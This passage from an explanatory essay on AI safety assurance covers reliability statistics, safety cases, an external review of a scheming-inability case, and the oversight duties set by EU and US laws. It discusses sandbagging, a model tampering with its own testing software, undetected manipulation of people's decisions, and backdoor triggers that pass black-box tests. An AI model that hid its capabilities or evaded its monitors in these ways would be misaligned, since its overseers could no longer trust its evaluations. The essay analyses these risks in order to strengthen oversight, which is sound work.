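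The calculation also depends on the linking assumption. If a fault could be absent from the tests but present in every real request, the clean test record would add nothing, and the chance of failure could be as high as 10%. If no kind of request is more than ten times as common in use as in testing, the upper limit on that chance is 39 in a million. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that assessors can also build doubt about the independence of their tests into the method.

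A single failure weakens this argument far more than it weakens an ordinary test record. It proves that the agent has a fault, so the operator can no longer rely on the 90% chance that it had none, and the operator has not stated how often a faulty agent might fail. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that with some starting beliefs, no number of clean tests after a failure can restore the conclusion. An assessor can avoid this by also stating, before testing, how likely the failure rate is to fall in each of several ranges.

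### The parts of a safety case

A safety case combines all of this in writing. It makes a claim about a particular system in a particular use, gives the evidence, and explains how the evidence supports the claim. The author splits a large claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt any part of the case a *defeater*.

The refund operator's main claim might be that this version of the agent, using the current payment service, can cost the company at most $5,000 before staff switch it off. This claim depends on three smaller claims.

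| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The service never pays out more than 5,000 dollars in a day | A proof about the code, and tests with simultaneous refunds | The total resets at midnight, so a thief could take 10,000 dollars within minutes |
| The agent can't cause an irreversible loss in any other way | A list of its tools and permissions, and a red team's attempts to get round them | Another department has given it a tool that issues gift vouchers |
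| Staff find a theft and switch the agent off the same evening | Planted cases and timed shutdown drills | Nobody checks refunds on public holidays |

The midnight reset makes the main claim false even though the proof about the code is correct. The operator could fix this by having the service count refunds over the last 24 hours. Other defeaters remove the reason to believe the claim without showing that it is false. For example, the engineers may have run their tests on an older version of the service.

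All three smaller claims must be true, so the operator's doubts about them add up. If the operator is 99% sure of each, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 3%. This sum is an upper limit whether or not the doubts have a common cause, unlike the product of two monitors' miss rates.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer doesn't want. The company argued that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm inside the company: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use that knowledge. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them.

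Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, looked for flaws in this argument. Six reviewers, who had little contact with Google DeepMind, spent about a day a week on it for three months. Each read the case alone before discussing it, so that they wouldn't all adopt the same view. They then worked out for themselves how the model might cause harm, went through the argument step by step to list defeaters, and judged how strongly each piece of evidence supported its claim.

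Some problems were in the wording. The case didn't define severe harm or make clear whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. The reviewers also found historical incidents in which people caused huge losses without stealth. In 2012, for example, a faulty software update caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lose more than $460 million.

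The reviewers then wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original case doesn't justify its conclusion.

1. The tests can't support the claim. Nobody had ruled out that the model was sandbagging. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness checked the same thing, which was whether the model noticed that it had to change a settings file to finish its task. The reviewers counted these eleven as about three separate tests.

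2. The case relies too much on human oversight. It doesn't specify who would check the model's work or how quickly they could stop it. AI systems work faster than employees, and many copies can make the same mistake at once. In Google DeepMind's own tests, models changed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection.

3. Tests of the product aren't enough without checks on the organisation that makes it. Results for one version may not apply to the next, the model might tamper with the testing software, and commercial pressure might weaken the oversight.

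Sandbagging is particularly damaging to the case because a model that did badly on purpose could hide both stealth and situational awareness. The conclusion would still hold if the model had only one of these abilities, but sandbagging can make both sets of tests fail together.

The reviewers judged the results to be moderate evidence that the model did badly at these tasks, but only weak evidence that it would lack the same abilities in use. They concluded from experience in other safety-critical industries that black-box tests alone can't provide enough assurance for a release that could cause severe harm.

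That verdict is harsh, because the reviewers judged the document as if Google DeepMind had used it for a release decision. They couldn't tell whether it had, and the document may have been only a research exercise. Bloomfield also helped to develop Assurance 2.0, the method the review applied, so a case written without that method could be expected to fall short of its standards. The counter-cases don't show that the model would have caused harm, and the reviewers praised Google DeepMind for publishing a clearer argument than most developers do. Their specific objections are still convincing. For instance, anyone can check that nine of the eleven tests are nearly the same.

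### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer should first check which decision the case supports, which version of the system it covers, and what change would make it expire. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers list the ways a system could cause harm and pick out the weakest parts of the argument before reading the developer's answers.

The reviewer can then ask what each safeguard assumes, who checked that assumption, what would show that it had failed, and which other safeguards share it. Good answers for the refund agent might look like this.

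| Safeguard | What it assumes | Who checked it | What would show failure | Shared assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment limit | All money leaves through the payment service | An engineer who didn't build the service | A payment in the bank's records that the service didn't count | Staff review also relies on the service's records |
| Training guarantee | The released agent came from the recorded data and procedure | An auditor who reran parts of the training | A fingerprint that doesn't match | The scan also applies to only one version |
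| Scan with a probe | An unknown trigger leaves the same traces as known ones | A team that planted faults without telling the inspectors | A trigger in an agent that the scan had cleared | The monitor may use the same probe |
| Monitor | Thefts look different from honest requests | Staff who planted cases in live traffic | A loss in the accounts with no alert | Staff review depends on its alerts |
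| Staff review | Staff have time to recognise a theft | Someone outside the review team | Missed planted cases or a growing queue | The payment limit needs staff to stop repeated thefts |

"The developer checked it" is a weak answer in the third column, especially if the team that did the checking would lose its bonus if the release were delayed. An empty box in the fourth column is worse, because the safeguard could stop working without anyone noticing.

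When two safeguards rely on the same assumption, the reviewer should ask which safeguards would still work if it were false. For example, if a monthly update makes the probe unreliable, the scan no longer applies and a monitor that uses the same probe may miss thefts, but the payment limit still works. Unless the operator has tested the scan and the monitor together, the reviewer should count only the better of the two.

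## What laws and company policies require beyond testing

A reviewer can ask for all of this evidence, but the developer may have no legal duty to produce it. The European Union has the most detailed rules. Developers of the most advanced models there must monitor them after release but can mostly choose their other safeguards. American state laws rely more on published safety plans and incident reports.

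### The EU's duties for the most advanced models

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose advanced capabilities could cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a copy of the relevant clause, lists four duties:

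1. evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing
2. assess and mitigate systemic risks
3. track and report serious incidents
4. protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

Testing is the only kind of safety evidence that this clause names. Developers must also reduce the risks they find, but the clause doesn't specify how or by how much. These duties began in August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's powers to demand information, examine models and order recalls began a year later.

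A developer can demonstrate compliance by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted for the Commission, or by other means. The Code's objectives state that following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance (copy published by Zacherl, 2025). The experts who led work on its safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter far more demanding than current industry practice.

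### The four measures in the Code

The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, clearly requires only one of the four measures, monitoring. A developer has to gather information about a model's abilities, tendencies and effects for as long as the model is on the market. If the developer runs its own product based on the model, such as a chatbot, it has to monitor the model there too. The Code lists eleven possible methods, including user feedback, rewards for reporting faults, and logs that protect users' privacy. Developers have to take the list into account but don't have to use every method.

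This monitoring is mainly meant to show whether the risk is still acceptable. The Code doesn't set a minimum share of harmful actions that a monitor must catch, or a maximum time for stopping them. In the refund example, staff found 90% of harmful actions when they checked every alert, but 9% when they checked 100 alerts a day. A regulator could still argue that checking 100 a day isn't "appropriate".

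The Code is less clear about whether developers must inspect a model's internals. The people who evaluate a model must have adequate access to it, including its activations "as appropriate". The same rule covers the independent evaluators whom developers normally have to involve before release. A developer could argue that, for a particular risk, querying the model was enough. But evaluations must also be at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. If probes become more reliable, the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, could argue that an evaluation without them no longer qualifies.

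The Code's examples of suitable safeguards for training include filtering the data and using techniques that provide "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees". A developer doesn't have to use either, but it must check its training data for signs of tampering or reduce the risk of sabotage in another way. Such a check might find clumsy poisoning, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the finished model.

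Input and output filters are also optional, as is limiting access to vetted users. A sandbox, a sealed environment that stops a model from copying its own weights out of the company, is the only architectural constraint that comes close to being compulsory. A developer can use an equivalent protection instead, and the duty ends once the developer publishes the weights. A good sandbox would also make attacks like the one on Hugging Face harder, but it wouldn't limit the refunds an agent can issue after release.

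### Risk estimates without a number

The Code requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but they can give the estimate in words, such as "moderate", or "unlikely" with "high" impact. After 10,000 clean tests, the refund agent could still have a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. Many people would call such a failure unlikely, but at that rate the agent would take 300 serious harmful actions a day.

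Developers also decide how much risk is acceptable. They divide each risk into tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and explain why a model in a given tier is safe enough. They have to add a safety margin for weak tests and for safeguards that attackers might bypass, but they choose its size. If the risk is unacceptable by their own criteria, they can't release the model until they reduce it.

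The Code requires some of the reasoning that a release decision needs. Evaluation results have to be a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test, which is close to a linking assumption. A developer can support this by documenting how the test conditions differ from real ones. The developer's report to the AI Office also has to describe foreseeable conditions under which the case for release would no longer hold. If the developer deliberately changes the model in a way that undermines that case, it has to complete a new assessment before releasing the change.

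One exemption relies heavily on black-box tests. A developer can skip outside evaluation of a risk if the new model is "similarly safe" to an earlier model that qualifies as a safe reference. The new model must not score materially higher than the earlier one on tests of relevant abilities. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no difference between the models that would materially raise the risk.

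This makes sense for misuse, because a model that knows less chemistry is unlikely to be more useful to someone trying to poison people. It makes much less sense for hidden triggers, because a backdoored copy of the earlier model could get exactly the same scores without the developer knowing about the backdoor.

The Code is much more precise about reporting serious incidents. A developer normally has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health or property. OpenAI told the Australian agency about the Medicare breach 29 days after documenting it. A five-day limit would be a large improvement, but these reports go to regulators, so a developer could meet the deadline without warning the victim. Each period also starts only when the developer learns that its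 model was involved, so a developer with poor monitoring can report later without breaking the rule.

### High-risk systems and the delayed deadline

Other parts of the AI Act cover "high-risk" systems, which include those used in employment, education, law enforcement, credit, insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure, according to the law firm Cooley. The refund agent doesn't clearly fall into any of these groups. Its operator also doesn't have the duties for advanced models if it bought the model from someone else. The operator may therefore have no legal duty to monitor the agent under either set of rules, even though the agent can cause irreversible losses.

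The European Commission's *Article 72*, which gives the law as amended in July 2026, requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The provider must write a monitoring plan and, where relevant, study how the system interacts with other AI systems. The effort must be proportionate to the risk. Like the Code, the article sets no minimum detection rate.

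This monitoring checks whether a system still meets the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, so it has little to check until those requirements apply. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. For AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The duties for the most advanced general-purpose models didn't change. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which gives the legislators' reasons, attributes the unexpectedly heavy burden on companies partly to delays in preparing technical standards. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, so providers of stand-alone systems may have as little as three months to use them before the requirements apply.

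The same amendment comes closer to making safeguards compulsory for one kind of harm. From 2 December 2026, a provider can't market a system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, unless it has adequate safeguards. A system intended for that purpose is illegal even with safeguards. The recitals suggest cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and detecting abuse. The provider can choose among these, but the safeguards must demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely, a threshold the law doesn't quantify.

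The words "foreseeably and reproducibly" limit what this approach can do about hidden triggers. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen a trigger, the provider hasn't broken this rule by releasing the system. The provider still has to correct misuse that it observes or that somebody reports.

### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They can choose any of the four measures. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, but it sets no numerical limit on how probable a catastrophe may be.

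Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. They have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but allows 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Some states have moved towards outside checks. California followed SB 53 with laws on AI auditors in 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. An audit's value depends on what the auditor can examine. An auditor who can only query the model faces the same limits as the developer's own testers, and reading documents alone can confirm that a company followed its plan even if the plan was weak.

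### Company promises and the White House accord

Companies can promise more than the law requires, but they can also withdraw those promises. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, centers on plans for improving safety and regular reports on risk. It also dropped an earlier promise to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

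OpenAI's September 2026 statement on safety cases concerns whether to begin a frontier training run, a decision that comes before release. The Medicare breach is a good reason to examine risks that early, since the model involved was still in training and evaluation. A safety case at that stage can't rely on tests of a finished model because none exists yet, so it has to rely mainly on limits on what the model can access during training, the training method, and monitoring of the run.

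Anthropic also promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). This could make it much easier to inspect a model's internals, but working on site doesn't guarantee access to the model, as the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach found.

Later that month, six technology companies signed a White House accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so ignoring it wouldn't break the law.

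A large developer has to keep the promises it makes in the framework that SB 53 requires. But it can still publish a weaker framework later, as long as it explains the change.

The table compares what the main instruments require. "Optional" means that a developer can use the measure to meet a more general duty.

| Instrument | Architectural constraint | Training-time guarantee | Inspection of internals | Deployment monitoring | Numerical limit on risk |
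|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, advanced models | Optional | Optional | Optional | Incident tracking and reports required | None |
| Code of Practice, safety chapter | Optional in products; sandbox or equivalent for the developer's own security | Optional; check for tampering or equivalent required | Access "as appropriate" | Required | None |
| AI Act, Article 72 on high-risk systems | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Required | None |
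| EU ban on AI-generated intimate images | Optional, if safeguards are adequate overall | Optional, if safeguards are adequate overall | Optional, if safeguards are adequate overall | Correction of observed or reported misuse required | None |
| California SB 53 | Optional | Optional | Optional | Incident reports required | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Optional | Optional | Optional | Incident reports required | None |
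| White House accord | No legal duty | No legal duty | No legal duty | No legal duty | No legal duty |

### How aviation sets a number

Aircraft makers must ensure that a critical function such as flight control fails at most once in a billion hours of operation, according to Levy and Perl's *Bounding the Black Box*. Engineers assess how serious a failure of each aircraft function would be and set the permitted failure probability accordingly. A separate standard, DO-178, requires them to document each stage of software development and trace the software back to its requirements.

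Aviation regulators limit how often a failure may occur, with stricter limits for more serious failures. Tests alone couldn't show that software meets the strictest limits because, as Butler and Finelli calculated, the testing would take far too long. Much of the reason to trust the software therefore comes from evidence about how it was designed and developed.

Levy and Perl report that investigators have never attributed a commercial crash to a failure in software certified under DO-178. That record depends on what counts as a software failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The software did what its designers had specified, but the specification was dangerous. AI rules copied from aviation would have the same problem if a developer wrote down the wrong requirement.

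AI developers would also struggle to provide the design evidence. An engineer can trace a line of ordinary code to the requirement it implements, but nobody can do this for each of a language model's billions of weights. Even in aviation, a working group of the standards body EUROCAE is still working out how to certify neural networks. Developers could more easily provide this evidence for the payment service around the refund agent, because engineers can trace its spending limit to a few lines of code.

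### Whether to make other evidence compulsory

Many specialists support checks beyond a developer's own tests. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 possible measures. Three stood out: outside audits before release, risk assessments before release, and the sharing of incident reports and security information. The survey measured only what experts expected to work. An outside audit could also consist entirely of black-box tests.

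Tlaie and Farrell go further and argue that outside evaluators should be able to examine a model's internals. They compare black-box evaluation to doing biology without a microscope. Developers assessing their own models also have commercial reasons to be lenient. Other industries already undergo deeper scrutiny. EU rules for very large online platforms give auditors access to source code, and outside assessors of high-risk medical devices often review algorithms and training data.

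Critics argue that the people and facilities for such audits don't yet exist. Tlaie and Farrell accept that this is a problem but think that waiting would allow weak practices to become the norm. They suggest starting with the most advanced models and the most dangerous uses. Regulators would need more staff too. The experts who led the Code's safety chapter wanted the EU to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team working on the AI Act to 200.

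The inspection methods are a bigger problem. Tlaie and Farrell expect inspection to reveal harmful abilities wherever a developer releases the model, but the evidence so far falls well short of that. In the sandbagging game, a team with access to the models' internals correctly classified only one of five models on its first attempt. A law that required developers to pass a scan this unreliable would block some safe models and certify some dangerous ones.

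Other measures can make a system noticeably less useful even when they work, as differentially private training and CaMeL did. A law that required either technique for every AI system would reduce usefulness even for companies whose mistakes are easy to fix.

Developers also worry about trade secrets and stolen weights. The AI Act requires regulators to keep the information they receive confidential, and the Code requires evaluators who need access to commercial secrets to agree to protect them. These rules don't stop thieves from breaking into an auditor's computers, which is one reason to hold audits on the developer's premises.

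Levy and Perl want a public authority to set a numerical limit, which raises a similar question about timing. If a regulator demanded a limit of one failure in a billion requests today, honest developers of most free-text agents could not prove they met it. Less careful developers might submit a figure based on assumptions nobody could check.

A law could reasonably treat mature measures differently from experimental ones. Where an agent can cause irreversible losses, regulators could already require limits on its spending and permissions, logs it can't alter, and planted cases to measure how much the monitors miss. For experimental inspection methods such as probes, they could require developers to give qualified evaluators access and report the results, without making release depend on passing a particular scan.

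They could also require developers to state the upper limit that their evidence supports for each serious harm and the assumptions behind it, or to admit that they have no such limit. This would take little effort, and a regulator who saw the refund agent's upper limit of 300 serious harmful actions a day would probably not accept "unlikely" as a description of the risk.
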